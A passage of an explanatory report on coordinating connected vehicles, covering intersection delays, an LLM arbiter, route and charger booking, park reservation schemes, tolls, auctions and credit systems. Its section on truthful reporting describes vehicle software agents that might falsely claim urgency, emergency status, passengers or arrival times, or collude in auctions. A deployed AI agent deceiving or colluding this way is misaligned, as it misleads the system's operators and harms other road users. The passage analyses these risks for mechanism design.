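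The first test used a small Braess network with two versions of the travel-cost formula. Without intervention, 17% of the traffic used the connecting link under one version and 31% under the other, and the average cost was 2 in both cases. Adding a delay of 0.2 at each of the link's two intersections kept everyone off it, so nobody experienced the delay, and the average cost fell to 1.87 and 1.69, the lowest possible.

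Another test used a standard model of Sioux Falls with 24 intersections. Delays of up to two minutes per intersection closed 71% of the gap between the user equilibrium and the system optimum, and delays of up to 30 seconds closed 51%. The gap was small, so total travel time fell by about 2.5% and 1.9%.

It's unclear whether real intersections could impose such delays. Kosay and colleagues checked their assumption in a detailed traffic simulation of one intersection, with shifts of only 10 seconds. They had to shorten the shift when another car followed closely, so that the cars stayed in order. For example, a 10-second delay became 6 seconds if the next car's request was only 7 seconds later. This makes the method weakest in dense traffic. The manager must also postpone the crossing itself, because moving a request down the list would not delay anyone at an empty intersection, and the intersection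 in the endless-queue example has almost no waiting cars.

Cities could also convert some intersections and keep lights at the rest. *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this on a simulated network of 14 real intersections in Colorado Springs. At the converted intersections, automated cars regulate traffic using behaviour learned in training, without bookings. Converting six intersections and keeping lights at the other eight performed poorly. The suggested causes are the layout of the network, the routes that cars took, and a bad choice of intersections to convert.

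### A language model as arbiter

*LIDSA* describes a system with no lights or bookings, in which a language model assigns right of way. Approaching cars send their turn, priority class and preference for saving energy. The model receives a description of the queues and the first car on each approach, then gives each approach one of three roles. An approach marked "clear" may proceed, one marked "yield" must let a conflicting approach go first, and two crowded approaches marked "share" both move at reduced speed.

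A conventional program uses these roles to set each car's speed. For example, a yielding car slows down to arrive just after cars from the other approach have cleared the intersection.

The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, took 1.6 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow for decisions at the stop line. The system therefore starts to consider cars 400 metres away and enforces the roles only in the last 200, which leaves about 14 seconds to decide at 50 km/h. It also stores each decision and reuses it in similar situations. In medium traffic, it called the model about 19 times in an hour and reused stored decisions 99% of the time.

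The simulation used a four-way intersection with one lane on each approach and traffic at 24%, 63% and 94% of the intersection's estimated capacity with lights. The table shows the average delay in seconds per car.

| Control | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-cycle light | 25.1 | 203.7 | 360.4 |
| Adaptive light | 24.1 | 199.2 | 344.7 |
| Tile bookings | 15.1 | 87.2 | 287.0 |
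| Speed advice from a virtual light | 23.8 | 72.9 | 264.1 |
| Language model | 10.5 | 22.2 | 261.7 |

The language model probably had such a large lead in medium traffic mostly because the alternatives were weak. Cars could request a booking only within 60 metres of the intersection, about 4 seconds away at 50 km/h, while the language model's system could plan from 400 metres. The lights also did strangely badly, delaying cars by more than three minutes with 37% of their capacity to spare. Left-turning cars that blocked the single lane may be the reason. In heavy traffic, the language model beat the virtual light by only 1%.

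The test also doesn't show that the system needs a language model. The model's instructions set a fixed order of precedence: emergency vehicles first, then sharing between equally crowded approaches, and then priority class, waiting time and queue pressure. Before the simulation, the researchers tested how well five models followed such rules, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 99.3% of the answers right. A short conventional program would get all of them right without a 1.6-second delay. A language model might be more useful in situations that the rules don't cover, but the simulation didn't include any.

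Fixed rules also provide the safety check. A monitor watches the intersection's tiles, and if two cars on conflicting paths occupy the same tile, it slows the later one to 2 metres per second until the tile is clear. This check is weaker than a binding booking, which keeps the second car out. If the language model doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the system tells all nearby approaches to proceed, whereas a car in Dresner and Stone's design waits if it gets no reply. No call to the model failed in the simulation, so this fallback was never used. The results cover delays, queues, fuel and drivers' declared preferences, but not collisions or near misses.

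Most of the earlier systems that *LIDSA* reviews use language models to run traffic lights. In LLMLight, a model chooses the next green phase, and in iLLM-TSC, a model checks another controller's choice and can overrule it, for example when an ambulance approaches. The cars don't negotiate with each other in any of these systems. In *LIDSA*, they send requests to a single arbiter, which decides, much as the roadside computer does in the lane-change system *MIND-CAVs*.

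*LIDSA* also tests only one isolated intersection. The researchers expect that neighbouring intersections would have to coordinate, because a decision that suits one could conflict with decisions at the next. The cars had no other route to choose, so the test doesn't show whether shorter waits would attract more drivers than a road can carry.

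## Can a whole road trip be booked before it starts?

In the endless-queue example, the local road had room for 1,200 cars an hour, but 1,800 chose it. If drivers booked the whole trip before setting off, the first 1,200 to ask would get the local road. The other 600 would book the arterial, and nobody would queue.

### A ledger for every road

An advance-booking system divides time into slots and records how many vehicles will be on each road in each slot. A request succeeds only if every road on the route has room when the vehicle would get there. Otherwise the vehicle leaves later or goes another way.

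Menelaou, Kolios and colleagues, in *Controlling road congestion via a low-complexity route reservation approach*, borrowed the idea from air traffic control, which holds aircraft on the ground until a runway slot is free. In their design, one roadside computer keeps the ledgers for a whole district. A road has room if

bookings ÷ (length × lanes) ≤ critical density

in every slot that the vehicle would spend on it. The critical density is the number of cars per kilometre of lane at which a road carries the most traffic. Above it, cars slow down so much that fewer get through. In the district that Menelaou and colleagues simulated, it was 40 cars per kilometre. A one-lane street 200 metres long therefore has room for eight cars at a time. The ledger assumes a speed of 40.5 km/h, at which each car needs 18 seconds to cross, so the street can take about 27 cars a minute. *Route Reservation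 Architecture in Tandem Transportation Networks* (2021) applies the same test to a chain of road sections with on-ramps.

For example, a car might plan to leave at 8:00 and drive for ten minutes to a fork, where it can take either Mill Road and the bridge (six minutes) or the ring road and the tunnel (eight minutes). Other bookings have filled the bridge from 8:13 to 8:17, but every other road has room.

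| Departure | Route | Time on the bridge | Reply | Arrival | Minutes of driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | bridge | 8:14–8:16 | refused | – | – |
| 8:03 | bridge | 8:17–8:19 | accepted | 8:19 | 16 |
| 8:00 | tunnel | – | accepted | 8:18 | 18 |

Menelaou and colleagues' system looks for the earliest arrival, so it would book the tunnel. The driver would arrive a minute sooner but drive two minutes longer and 4 km farther. Some drivers would rather leave three minutes later and take the shorter route.

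### Why the search is hard

In this design a car can wait only at its starting point, because streets have no room for cars to park at each junction until the next road is free. This makes the best trip much harder to find, because a car that reaches a junction early may be unable to continue if the next road is still full. If cars could wait anywhere, arriving early would never be a disadvantage, and a standard shortest-path program would find the best trip quickly.

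A later departure gets around one full road, but with two, the departure time that suits the first may miss the gap in the second road's bookings. To hit that gap exactly, the program may have to combine detours that add up to the right delay. This amounts to picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total, which becomes very slow as the list grows. Menelaou and colleagues prove that the problem with two full roads is NP-complete, so it is thought that no method can solve every case quickly.

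The program uses a shortcut that doesn't always find the best trip. It first searches for the quickest trip as if the car could wait at junctions. If that trip includes waits, the program delays the departure by the shortest of them and searches again, repeating this until no waits remain. In an example with four junctions, the shortcut finds a trip of 6 seconds, while the best trip takes 4.

### A test in San Francisco

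Menelaou and colleagues simulated 208 one-lane street segments in downtown San Francisco, with 1,000 to 8,000 cars entering per hour for two hours. Bookings made little difference at up to 6,000 cars an hour. At 8,000, the average drive took 136 seconds with bookings, compared with 2,164 seconds (36 minutes) when everyone took the shortest route regardless of traffic.

That baseline is weak, since few drivers would sit in a half-hour jam without trying another street. The more useful comparison is with a program that used the same booking requests to forecast travel times but refused none, so the requests were only declared intentions. Drives under that program averaged 695 seconds, five times as long as with binding bookings.

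These figures leave out the time cars waited before setting off. With binding bookings the average wait was about five minutes, so the whole trip took a little over seven. The forecasting program allowed a wait of at most one minute, so its trips took between 11.5 and 12.6 minutes. Trips were still shorter with binding bookings, but by less than a factor of two. About 75% of the booked cars took the shortest route, so most of the gain came from delaying departures and little from detours.

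*Assessment of Path Reservation in Distributed Real-Time Vehicle Guidance* (2013) gives some support to the distinction between forecasting traffic and refusing cars. It describes a log for each road, divided into one-minute slots, that is used only to predict travel times for later cars. Since no car is refused, the log can't stop a road from filling up. Typical trips became considerably shorter, but many exceptionally long ones remained, and the longest improved less than hoped.

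In the San Francisco test, the computer updated its ledgers from bookings alone and never checked them against the traffic. The system still worked when the simulated cars didn't keep to the assumed speed, but it was more sensitive to errors in each road's limit. When Menelaou and colleagues set the limit a quarter too high, congestion returned. When they set it a quarter too low, driving times hardly changed, but cars waited longer at the start. An operator who is unsure of a road's capacity should therefore use a low estimate. *交通网络均衡理论下道路预约出行效益研究* (roughly, "the benefits of road booking under network equilibrium theory") models a city with several kinds of transport. It puts the best quota at about 79% to 89% of a road's capacity and the resulting gain in average speed at 7.6%.

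All the cars in the San Francisco test obeyed their bookings. Menelaou and colleagues suggest tracking human drivers by GPS and rewarding or penalising them, but they didn't simulate drivers who ignore the system, who are the main difficulty on an open road.

### Exact times and fuller cars

A ledger that counts cars can only ensure that a road won't be too crowded. *A Combinatorial Dynamic Network Trajectory Reservation Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Levin, 2019) proposes booking a "space-time trajectory", a route with a guaranteed arrival time at every junction and at the destination. The program reserves a trajectory for each vehicle in an ordered list, one at a time.

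This could solve the platoon problem, because the platoon would already hold its slot when the side-road cars requested theirs. But the result depends on the order of the list, which the method takes as given, so somebody still has to decide whether the platoon or the side-road cars come first.

Exact times are also easier to miss. If a pedestrian delays a car by ten seconds, the car may lose its slot at every later junction. Trajectories are therefore better suited to roads where automated vehicles meet few other road users.

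Highway engineers have studied a simpler case, one road with a limited number of places. Edara and Teodorovic (2008), in *Model of an advance-booking system for highway trips*, describe "highway space inventory control", which manages space on a highway much as an airline manages its inventory of seats. Edara, Teodorović and colleagues (2011), in *A simulation-based methodology to compare the performance of highway space inventory control*, compared it with ramp metering, in which signals at the on-ramps limit how fast cars can join. In a simulation based on a real congested highway, booking produced about 35% more passenger miles than a kind of metering that responds to traffic and 45% more than metering with fixed timings.

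Vehicle miles were 4% lower with booking than with responsive metering, but each vehicle mile carried about 40% more people, which suggests that the system gave places to fuller vehicles. A ramp signal, by contrast, usually gives a bus the same priority as a car with one person in it. This is a gain for a city that wants to move people, but a driver travelling alone would probably have found it harder to get a place.

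### What is a slot worth?

In the two-route example, a ledger with 750 places on Route A produces the system optimum, and nobody does worse than at the user equilibrium.

Each place saves its holder 7.5 minutes, so all 2,000 drivers will want one. Under first come, first served, the places go to the drivers whose software sends requests first. The operator could instead assign them by the rotation that Hoffmann and colleagues propose, with a barrier or a fine to stop drivers from taking A out of turn.

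Free booking also encourages hoarding. A driver unsure whether to leave at 8:00 or 8:30 loses nothing by booking both, and a vehicle agent can do this for her every day. Shenzhen had a more organised version of this problem with parking. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Bay Park drops parking reservations amid scalper complaints* (2026), touts charged drivers 30 to 100 yuan (about $4 to $14) to secure free bookings at a popular park, and some also collected phone numbers and verification codes. The city tried a waiting list and loudspeaker warnings, with mixed results. In February 2026 it stopped taking bookings at the two main car parks and let drivers queue. Charging for the slots would have made touting less profitable, but it brings other problems.

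The operator also has to allow for people who book and don't come. If one in ten stays away, it has to issue 833 places to get 750 cars (750 ÷ 0.9). If everyone then turns up, A takes 18.3 minutes instead of 17.5, but total travel time rises by only 69 car-minutes, or less than 0.2%.

If 833 drivers each independently have a 10% chance of not showing up, the number who arrive will almost always be between 720 and 780. Events that change many plans at once, such as rain on a beach day, are a bigger risk for the operator than this random variation.

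Overbooking does little harm on Route A because traffic there slows down gradually. On the San Francisco streets, where congestion returned when the limit was set too high, overbooking would do more harm if everyone turned up than leaving a few places empty. An intersection that grants slots by the tile can't be overbooked, because two cars can't use the same tile at once.

### Drivers who already book

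Shenzhen also makes drivers book a slot to enter the Dapeng Peninsula, a coastal resort area, on busy days. They choose a morning, afternoon or evening arrival and can leave at any time. China Daily's *Shenzhen less jammed on holiday due to car appointment register system* credits the first trial, over the 2018 Labour Day holiday, with a 13% fall in the city's congestion index and a 7% rise in average speed. These figures give no evidence of what the bookings achieved, because they compare the second day of the holiday with the first, and the booking rule applied on both. They also cover the whole city, although only 19,551 vehicles entered the peninsula on the second day.

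Shenzhen has had to adjust its booking rules for cars visiting Dapeng. The Shenzhen Municipal Health Commission's *Reservations needed for holiday vehicles to Dapeng* (2020) gives a quota of 40,000 cars a day and allows drivers who report a delay to arrive six hours late. Wang's *Shenzhen to reinstate private-car booking for Dapeng Peninsula May 1-Oct 7* (2026) reports a quota of 33,000, including 8,000 for businesses. Drivers held up by traffic now get 12 hours. Because drivers can arrive so late, the scheme limits the number of cars per day far better than the number per hour.

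The 2026 rules also penalise hoarding. Drivers who miss three bookings lose the right to book for the rest of the year, and those who cancel and rebook more than three times lose their holiday bookings. Driving in without a booking carries a 300 yuan fine and a demerit point.

Several US national parks have run similar schemes, and Arches National Park in Utah offers better evidence. Visits there grew by 73% between 2011 and 2021, and rangers often had to close the gate because the car parks were full. In 2022 the park began requiring timed tickets for part of the year. The National Park Service describes a later version with one-hour entry windows between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. and a $2 processing fee. In its *Frequently Asked Questions on the Timed Entry System*, the agency reports that the trials from 2022 to 2024 eliminated the closures and made parking easier, although checking each vehicle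 at the entrance took longer.

The closures returned as soon as the first trial ended in October 2022. KSL's *Arches National Park to weigh future of timed-entry program* reports that in the following week the main car parks often filled between 7:30 and 10 a.m., and the park then had to hold back visitors for three to five hours. Such a fast change is hard to attribute to anything but the end of ticketing. However, some of the relief during the scheme came from lower demand. A study reported in KSL's *Arches tested a timed-entry program in 2022. Here's what happened afterward* found that the scheme cut visits by 9% from 2022 to 2024, though visitors' spending in the surrounding county grew by 22% after inflation.

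Requiring tickets also moved crowds to the hours when none were needed. Before Memorial Day weekend in 2025, the National Park Service warned of waits of up to an hour at the Arches entrance because it expected many visitors to arrive early in the morning or late in the afternoon. Heinz (2025) reports in *Glacier National Park Drops Reservation System As Crowds Keep Growing* that bookings at the Montana park eased midday traffic but pushed arrivals to other times of day.

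Glacier National Park based its quota for the Going-to-the-Sun Road, its main scenic route, on a typically busy day in 2019. In 2021 that came to 135,086 tickets, and the National Park Service sold three quarters of them 60 days in advance and the rest 48 hours in advance. Selling tickets two months ahead gives people time to change their minds. At the quieter North Fork entrance, the deputy superintendent complained of "a high no-show rate" in Peterson (2024), *Glacier Park seeing high number of no-shows at North Fork*.

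In February 2026 Arches, Glacier and Yosemite dropped their booking requirements, according to E&E News' *NPS drops reservation system at Yosemite, Arches and Glacier*, while Rocky Mountain National Park kept its own. Yosemite's managers had found that parking was available on most weekdays and concluded that a season-long requirement wasn't the best approach, according to The Washington Times (2026). By July, visitors and staff were describing traffic jams that lasted for hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These accounts from a crowded summer don't measure the traffic or show how many of the extra cars would have come anyway. They are also compatible with the managers' finding, since a park can have room on most weekdays and still need bookings at weekends.

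All these schemes record only when a car enters, at a gate or district boundary. Menelaou and colleagues' ledger also tracks when each car will leave each road. Exit times matter because a park that admits 100 cars an hour will still fill up if none leave.

### Booking a charger

Electric cars on a long trip also need charging plugs, which are scarce because each car blocks one while it charges. Suppose a motorway has two charging stations, 20 minutes apart, with one plug each. Three cars reach the first station five minutes apart, and each needs 30 minutes of charging. Any of them could continue to the second station, but if they all stop at the first, they wait 0, 25 and 50 minutes.

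With bookings, the second car's software would find the first plug taken and book the other one, which would be free when the car got there. The third car would wait 20 minutes at the first station. Total waiting would fall from 75 minutes to 20.

*On the effects of a centralized computer routing and reservation system* (2016) simulated advance booking on an existing public charging network. In one version, a central computer booked charging times to keep each trip as short as possible. In the other, each car planned its own trip from driving and charging times alone and ignored the queues. Without bookings, about 1% of the trips that needed a charge averaged less than 40 km/h, even with only 2,000 electric cars. To keep such slow trips to one in 10,000, the network could serve only about 700 cars. That number is out of date because charging networks have grown a great deal since 2016. Drivers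 today can often see on an app whether a plug is free, but several cars may already be heading for the same one.

A charging booking is also much easier to enforce than a place on a road, since the charger can withhold power from a car that hasn't booked. But a no-show wastes more at a charger, because it can leave a plug idle for half an hour while other cars wait, whereas an unused place on Route A leaves the road only slightly emptier.

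## Will vehicles tell the truth, and should a booking cost something?

Free bookings tempt drivers to hold several slots and use only one. A vehicle agent could also send false information to get a better slot. Its owner or the carmaker chooses the software, so a booking system can't assume the information is true.

| False report | Possible gain | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrival | An earlier place, if the manager sorts cars by reported time | The car has to turn up at that time |
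| Urgency | Priority over other cars | Nothing, unless priority costs something |
| Emergency status | Slots for its own lane only, while every other lane waits | A digital key that only emergency vehicles hold |
| Destination | Escape from a delay or charge on a particular route | Roadside computers can record the roads the car has already used |
| Several bookings | A choice of slots, and forecasts that steer other cars away | One booking per vehicle, or a charge for each |

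False claims of urgency are the hardest lies to catch because only the passenger knows how late she is. In *LIDSA*, where a language model assigns right of way, cars report their own priority class for free. If every car reported the highest class, the classes would not help the model decide which car should go first.

Emergency status is easier to check. Dresner and Stone used a yes-or-no flag in their simulation, but they note that a real system would need a secret key or similar safeguard to stop ordinary cars from setting the flag.

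A false destination could defeat the method of Kosay and colleagues, which delays cars on routes the planner wants to discourage. In their small Braess network, the discouraged route uses a link between two intersections. A driver who hid her plan to use the link would avoid the delay at the first intersection, but the planner could still delay her at the second because she would arrive there by the link.

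### Does it pay to misstate an arrival time?

Dresner and Stone wrote that vehicles "have no incentive to misrepresent" their arrival time and speed. Their intersection manager uses these figures to simulate the crossing, to estimate which car in a lane is in front, and to set how long a rejected car must wait before it sends another request.

A car in the middle of a queue could appear to be at the front by reporting an earlier arrival or a lower speed. But the manager would then grant a slot for that time and speed, and the car couldn't use it because another car would be in its way.

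Misreporting its arrival time doesn't let a car make useful requests more often either. A car ten seconds away has to wait half a second after a rejection. If it claimed to be 0.2 seconds away, it would have to wait only 0.1 seconds, but the false request would be no use to it, and it would still have to wait half a second after its next honest one. If it alternated the two, it would send an honest request every 0.6 seconds instead of every 0.5.

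Dresner and Stone's claim therefore seems to hold in their own design, where the manager handles requests one at a time. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows, for two cars, that it fails when a manager collects requests and sorts the cars by the times they report. Each car has a preferred crossing time, and crossing earlier or later is worse for it. The car that reports the earlier time goes first, and both must cross at the times the manager assigns.

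Suppose each car needs 2 seconds to cross, and the manager adds a 0.1-second gap. Car 1's preferred crossing time is 10.0 seconds and car 2's is 10.5. Both could speed up enough to arrive at least a second early.

| Reported times (car 1, car 2) | Car 1 crosses | Car 2 crosses | Car 1 is off by | Car 2 is off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0, 10.5 (both honest) | 10.0 | 12.1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10.0, 9.9 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
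| 9.2, 9.3 | 9.2 | 11.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If car 1 reports truthfully, car 2 saves a second by reporting 9.9. Car 1 can then report an even earlier time, and so on. In the last row, neither car can gain by changing its report, even though both reports are false. Several outcomes are stable in this way, and the cars may not settle on the same one.

Sayin and colleagues propose that cars send their true times to a program, which picks the stable outcome that is best for the pair. Neither car can do better by misreporting its times. Their proof covers only two cars at one intersection, so it doesn't show what would happen in a long queue.

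### A toll for the delay you cause

A toll works without any honest reports, because drivers reveal what their time is worth by paying or by going another way. In the two-route example, a driver who joins 750 cars on Route A costs them 7.5 minutes in total. Suppose she has to pay a toll worth 7.5 minutes of her own time. Drivers then choose A until

10 + x/100 + 7.5 = 25, which gives x = 750.

This is the system optimum. If all drivers value their time at €12 an hour, the toll is €1.50.

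Drivers gain nothing until the toll revenue is shared. Those on A arrive 7.5 minutes sooner than at the user equilibrium but pay €1.50 for it, while those on B take 25 minutes as before. The saving of 5,625 car-minutes, worth €1,125, goes to whoever collects the toll. If the operator shared it equally among the 2,000 drivers, each would get 56 cents.

The potential saving on any network depends on its price of anarchy, the total travel time at the user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. In the example it is 50,000 ÷ 44,375, or about 1.13. The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio can't exceed 4/3 on any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

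The proof is short. On each road, let x be the number of cars at the equilibrium, y the number at the optimum, and ax + b the travel time with x cars. Keep the travel times fixed at their equilibrium values. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving the cars to the optimum's routes can't reduce the total. Adding up over all roads,

Σ (ax + b)x ≤ Σ (ax + b)y.

Since (y − x/2)² is never negative, xy is at most y² + x²/4. Therefore

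Σ (ax + b)x ≤ Σ (ay + b)y + ¼ Σ ax².

The first sum on the right is the optimum's total time, and the last term is at most a quarter of the equilibrium's total time. So three quarters of the equilibrium's total is at most the optimum's total, which means the equilibrium's total is at most 4/3 of the optimum's.

The two-route example would reach this bound if Route A took no time when empty and 25 minutes with all 2,000 cars on it. Everyone would then take A, and the trip would take 25 minutes. At the optimum, half the cars would take A in 12.5 minutes, and the average trip across both routes would take 18.75 minutes.

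On real roads, travel time rises faster than linearly with traffic. For the Bureau of Public Roads curve, Kosay and colleagues cite an upper bound of about 2.15 on the ratio of total travel time at the equilibrium to total travel time at the optimum. In their model of Sioux Falls, the totals were 8.04 million and 7.75 million minutes, a ratio of only 1.04, so a toll could save very little there.

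Tolls on every road would also be expensive to run. *Transit Demand and Routing after Autonomous Vehicle Availability* (Boyles, Levin and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that tolls on 10% of roads could achieve 60% to 70% of the benefits. But tolling only some roads can push traffic onto the free ones, and drivers may misjudge tolls that change in real time. A vehicle agent could at least look up the current prices and compare routes for the driver.

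### Bidding for a slot

With a fixed toll, the operator can't tell who is in the greatest hurry at a given moment. An auction might reveal this, provided bidders have a reason to bid what a slot is worth to them.

Suppose three cars want the same slot, which is worth 90 cents to car A, 60 to B and 50 to C. If the winner pays its own bid, A does best by bidding just over 60, so it has to estimate the other bids. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A can safely bid 90, because it will pay 60 with any bid above that. B could win by bidding 95, but it would then pay 90 cents for a slot worth 60 to it.

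At an intersection, several cars can win the same auction if their paths don't conflict. Suppose B and C drive straight in opposite directions, and A would cross both their paths from a side street. B and C together value the slot at 110 cents, more than A's 90, so they should go first. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment rule, which extends the second-price auction to such cases, charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the others.

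| Winner | Value to the others without it | Value to the others with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 (A crosses) | 50 (C crosses) | 40 |
| C | 90 (A crosses) | 60 (B crosses) | 30 |

B wins with any bid above 40 and always pays 40, so it gains nothing by bidding more or less than 60. Like the toll on Route A, the payment charges drivers for the cost they impose on others.

The rule is vulnerable to collusion. Suppose crossing now is worth 200 cents to A, so that A should win and pay 110. If B and C agree to bid 200 each, they win, each pays 200 − 200 = 0, and A, who needed the slot most, has to wait. Strangers who meet for a few seconds would struggle to arrange this, but two cars running the same company's software might manage it.

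*A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (Vasirani and Ossowski, 2012) adds auctions to Dresner and Stone's tile bookings. The manager collects bids for one second, spends another second searching for the compatible set of bids with the highest total, and then confirms the winners. In heavy traffic, with about 80 bids in each auction, the total was almost always within 5% of the best that a much longer search could find.

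Vasirani and Ossowski rejected Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments because the manager would have to repeat its search without each winner in turn, which would take too long. Winners pay their own bids instead, which gives drivers a reason to bid low. Low bids can change who wins, although Vasirani and Ossowski argue that only the revenue is affected. If A needs the single slot more than B but bids 55, hoping to pay less, B wins it with an honest bid of 60.

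Another rule is meant to stop drivers from bidding high to scare others away from a slot and then rebooking it cheaply. A driver may replace a bid, for example because she is running late, but the new one must be at least as high. Early requests still have some advantage in the auction, because the manager can't safely withdraw a granted slot. A car that won with a 10-cent bid can therefore block one that offers €10 two seconds later.

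In the simulation of a single intersection, most bids were around €1. Drivers with high bids usually had about 30% less delay than those with low bids, but bidding more than €10 hardly helped because a high bidder could still be stuck behind a slow car. In heavy traffic, the auction also increased the average delay compared with first come, first served (FCFS), because one high bidder could hold up several cars that would have fitted through together.

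### Prices that follow demand

Vasirani and Ossowski tried to offset this cost by spreading traffic over the network. Each intersection sets a price for each approach and updates it continually:

new price = old price + old price × (demand − supply) ÷ supply

Demand is the number of cars that want to cross from that approach. Supply is half the number of cars on the approach when its traffic flow is highest, so the price starts to rise well before the road is full. For example, if supply is 20 cars, demand is 30 and the price is 10 cents, the new price is 15 cents. If demand then falls to 10, the price drops to 7.5 cents. Vasirani and Ossowski set the minimum price at zero, but a price of zero would never rise under this formula, so their program presumably started with a higher price.

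The prices were tested on a simplified map of Madrid's main roads, with more than 11,000 cars setting off within 50 minutes. In the version that combined prices with auctions, the current price was the minimum bid. Each driver considered only routes on which every price was within her budget, and took the one that would be quickest on empty roads.

With bidding, average trips were shorter than under first-come, first-served for 30 of the 42 pairs of origins and destinations. On one of the busiest pairs, the average fell from 57 minutes to 27. On the worst-affected pair, it rose from 9.8 minutes to 12.5. Drivers who bid between €1.50 and €2 had about half the delay of those who bid less than 50 cents.

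Prices without auctions gave a slightly lower average travel time than prices with auctions, so the shorter trips came from the prices, while the auctions determined who benefited most. The comparison with FCFS also overstates the benefit of prices, because drivers under FCFS took the shortest route regardless of congestion. A congestion forecast alone would have sent some of them another way.

### Auction or lottery?

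A simulation of Sioux Falls suggests that intersection auctions can shorten trips without doing much for the people who pay. Drivers settled on their fastest routes and bid the value of their time at every intersection. Compared with first-come, first-served, auctions cut the average trip by 495.9 seconds, and a lottery that picked a random car from those at the front of their lanes cut it by 476 seconds. In *Intersection auctions and reservation-based control in dynamic traffic assignment*, Levin and Boyles attribute the auctions' gain to the randomness of the bids. Boyles and colleagues report the experiment in more detail.

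As at the crossing of a main road and a side street, FCFS did badly because it ignored which road had more traffic. On one busy road the average queue was 58.1 cars under FCFS, 30.2 with auctions and 25 with the lottery. In the auctions and the lottery, after a road sends one car through, it immediately gets another chance with the next, so long queues have more opportunities to shrink. Cars waited longer at the intersections, but they saved more time on the less crowded roads between them.

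Most drivers who bid above average saved no more time than other drivers. Only some of those who valued their time at $69 an hour or more did clearly better. High bidders were often stuck behind low bidders because only the car at the front of each lane could bid.

Boyles and colleagues also let drivers add their bids to those of the cars ahead. This sharply cut waiting at intersections, but traffic between intersections slowed enough to cancel the gain. High bidders still didn't wait less than others, because a long queue of ordinary drivers could outbid one driver in a hurry.

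High bidders did better in Vasirani and Ossowski's study, perhaps because cars could bid before they reached the front of the lane. Even so, a city that only wants shorter queues should test a lottery first, because a lottery needs no payments and drivers have nothing to misreport.

### Priority without money

A delay can also discourage use of a route, but it isn't a perfect substitute for a toll because it wastes time, whereas a toll transfers money to someone else. If an operator held every car on Route A for 7.5 minutes, 750 cars would still choose it, but each would take 25 minutes and the whole gain would be lost.

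Kosay and colleagues' method of shifting request times avoids this waste when the delay keeps everyone off a route, as in their Braess network. In Sioux Falls some drivers did wait, but the method closed 71% of the gap even with those delays counted against it. The method could also make some cars' requests earlier, though their tests on whole networks used only delays.

Another possibility is a credit system, often called karma, in which drivers earn credits by yielding and spend them to go first. Suppose two commuters meet at the same junction on ten mornings, and each time one of them has to yield and loses 20 seconds. Each is in a hurry on two of those mornings, never when the other is, and minds a lost second five times as much then. If a coin toss decides who goes first, each will yield, on average, on one hurried morning and four ordinary ones. For each of them, that is as bad as losing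 180 seconds on ordinary mornings.

Now suppose that yielding earns one credit and going first costs one. Each commuter spends credits on her own hurried mornings and earns them on the other's, and they split the remaining six mornings equally. Both still yield five times, but only on ordinary mornings, so the weighted delay falls to 100 seconds each. Claiming to be in a hurry every day doesn't help a commuter, because she will run out of credits when she needs them.

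The example favours credits because the same two people keep meeting. A tourist who crosses the junction once has no use for credits, and neither does a resident about to move away. Kosay and colleagues, who mention a 2019 proposal by Censi and others as one such token system, object that an artificial currency may have little value outside the system. Letting drivers sell their credits would give them outside value, but rich drivers could then buy priority again.

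### Who can afford to go first?

An auction measures how much people will pay, which depends on their income as well as their hurry. A cleaner who is late for work may bid less than a lawyer who has time to spare. Vasirani and Ossowski reply that wealthier drivers would contribute more to maintaining and extending the roads. This defence is stronger if the money is spent on roads that poorer drivers use, or if everyone gets a refund.

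In the two-route example, a driver who values her time at €6 an hour wouldn't pay €1.50 to save 7.5 minutes. She would take Route B and need 25 minutes, as she did before the toll, so a refund of around 56 cents would leave her better off. On a real Route B, though, the 750 extra cars would slow her down, and the refund might not make up for the lost time.

*Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Spanish law would allow the auctions that Vasirani and Ossowski designed. Auctions and a private operator's profits are acceptable in principle. But roads are public property, and the law protects people's freedom to move on them, so drivers must have some way to cross without paying. Santos and colleagues suggest letting drivers cross for free after a certain wait, or offering a free alternative route.

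A free crossing would also limit bids. If anyone could cross free after waiting a minute, a driver who valued her time at 20 cents a minute would never bid more than 20 cents. Free crossings would also protect low bidders better than the original design. Vasirani and Ossowski argue that no car can lose forever, because once a car at the front of its lane has lost, the cars behind it can't bid. But cars in other lanes can still bid, and they may outbid it again.

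Santos and colleagues would let emergency vehicles cross first and for free. They also suggest discounts for full cars, low-emission cars, disabled drivers and people on low incomes, and perhaps a monthly limit on bookings. These measures would make the system fairer, but each discount also creates an incentive to misreport. For example, a vehicle agent could report three passengers who aren't there to get the discount for full cars.

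Privacy is harder to reconcile with the other safeguards. Santos and colleagues want operators to keep records of bids and slots, typically for five years, so that inspectors can check for discrimination. Those records could show where a car had been and how much its owner would pay to get there sooner. EU data protection law requires operators to keep the records secure, and Santos and colleagues also rule out prices based on personal profiles. An operator could reduce the risk by storing bids separately from owners' names, though a car's regular route may be enough to identify its owner.

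### When the roads collude

Owners of roads could collude as well as drivers. Suppose a private company owns Route A and wants as much revenue as possible. With a toll worth t minutes, 1,500 − 100t drivers choose A, so the revenue is

t × (1,500 − 100t),

which is highest at t = 7.5. The company would choose the toll that produces the system optimum, because drivers can always take Route B for free. Vasirani and Ossowski describe earlier simulations in which a team of intersections learned its prices together, and higher profits generally went with shorter trips there too.

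But if the same company owned Route B, or had an agreement with its owner, it could add €5 to the price of each route. Traffic would still divide in the best way, and drivers who had to make the trip would have no cheaper route.

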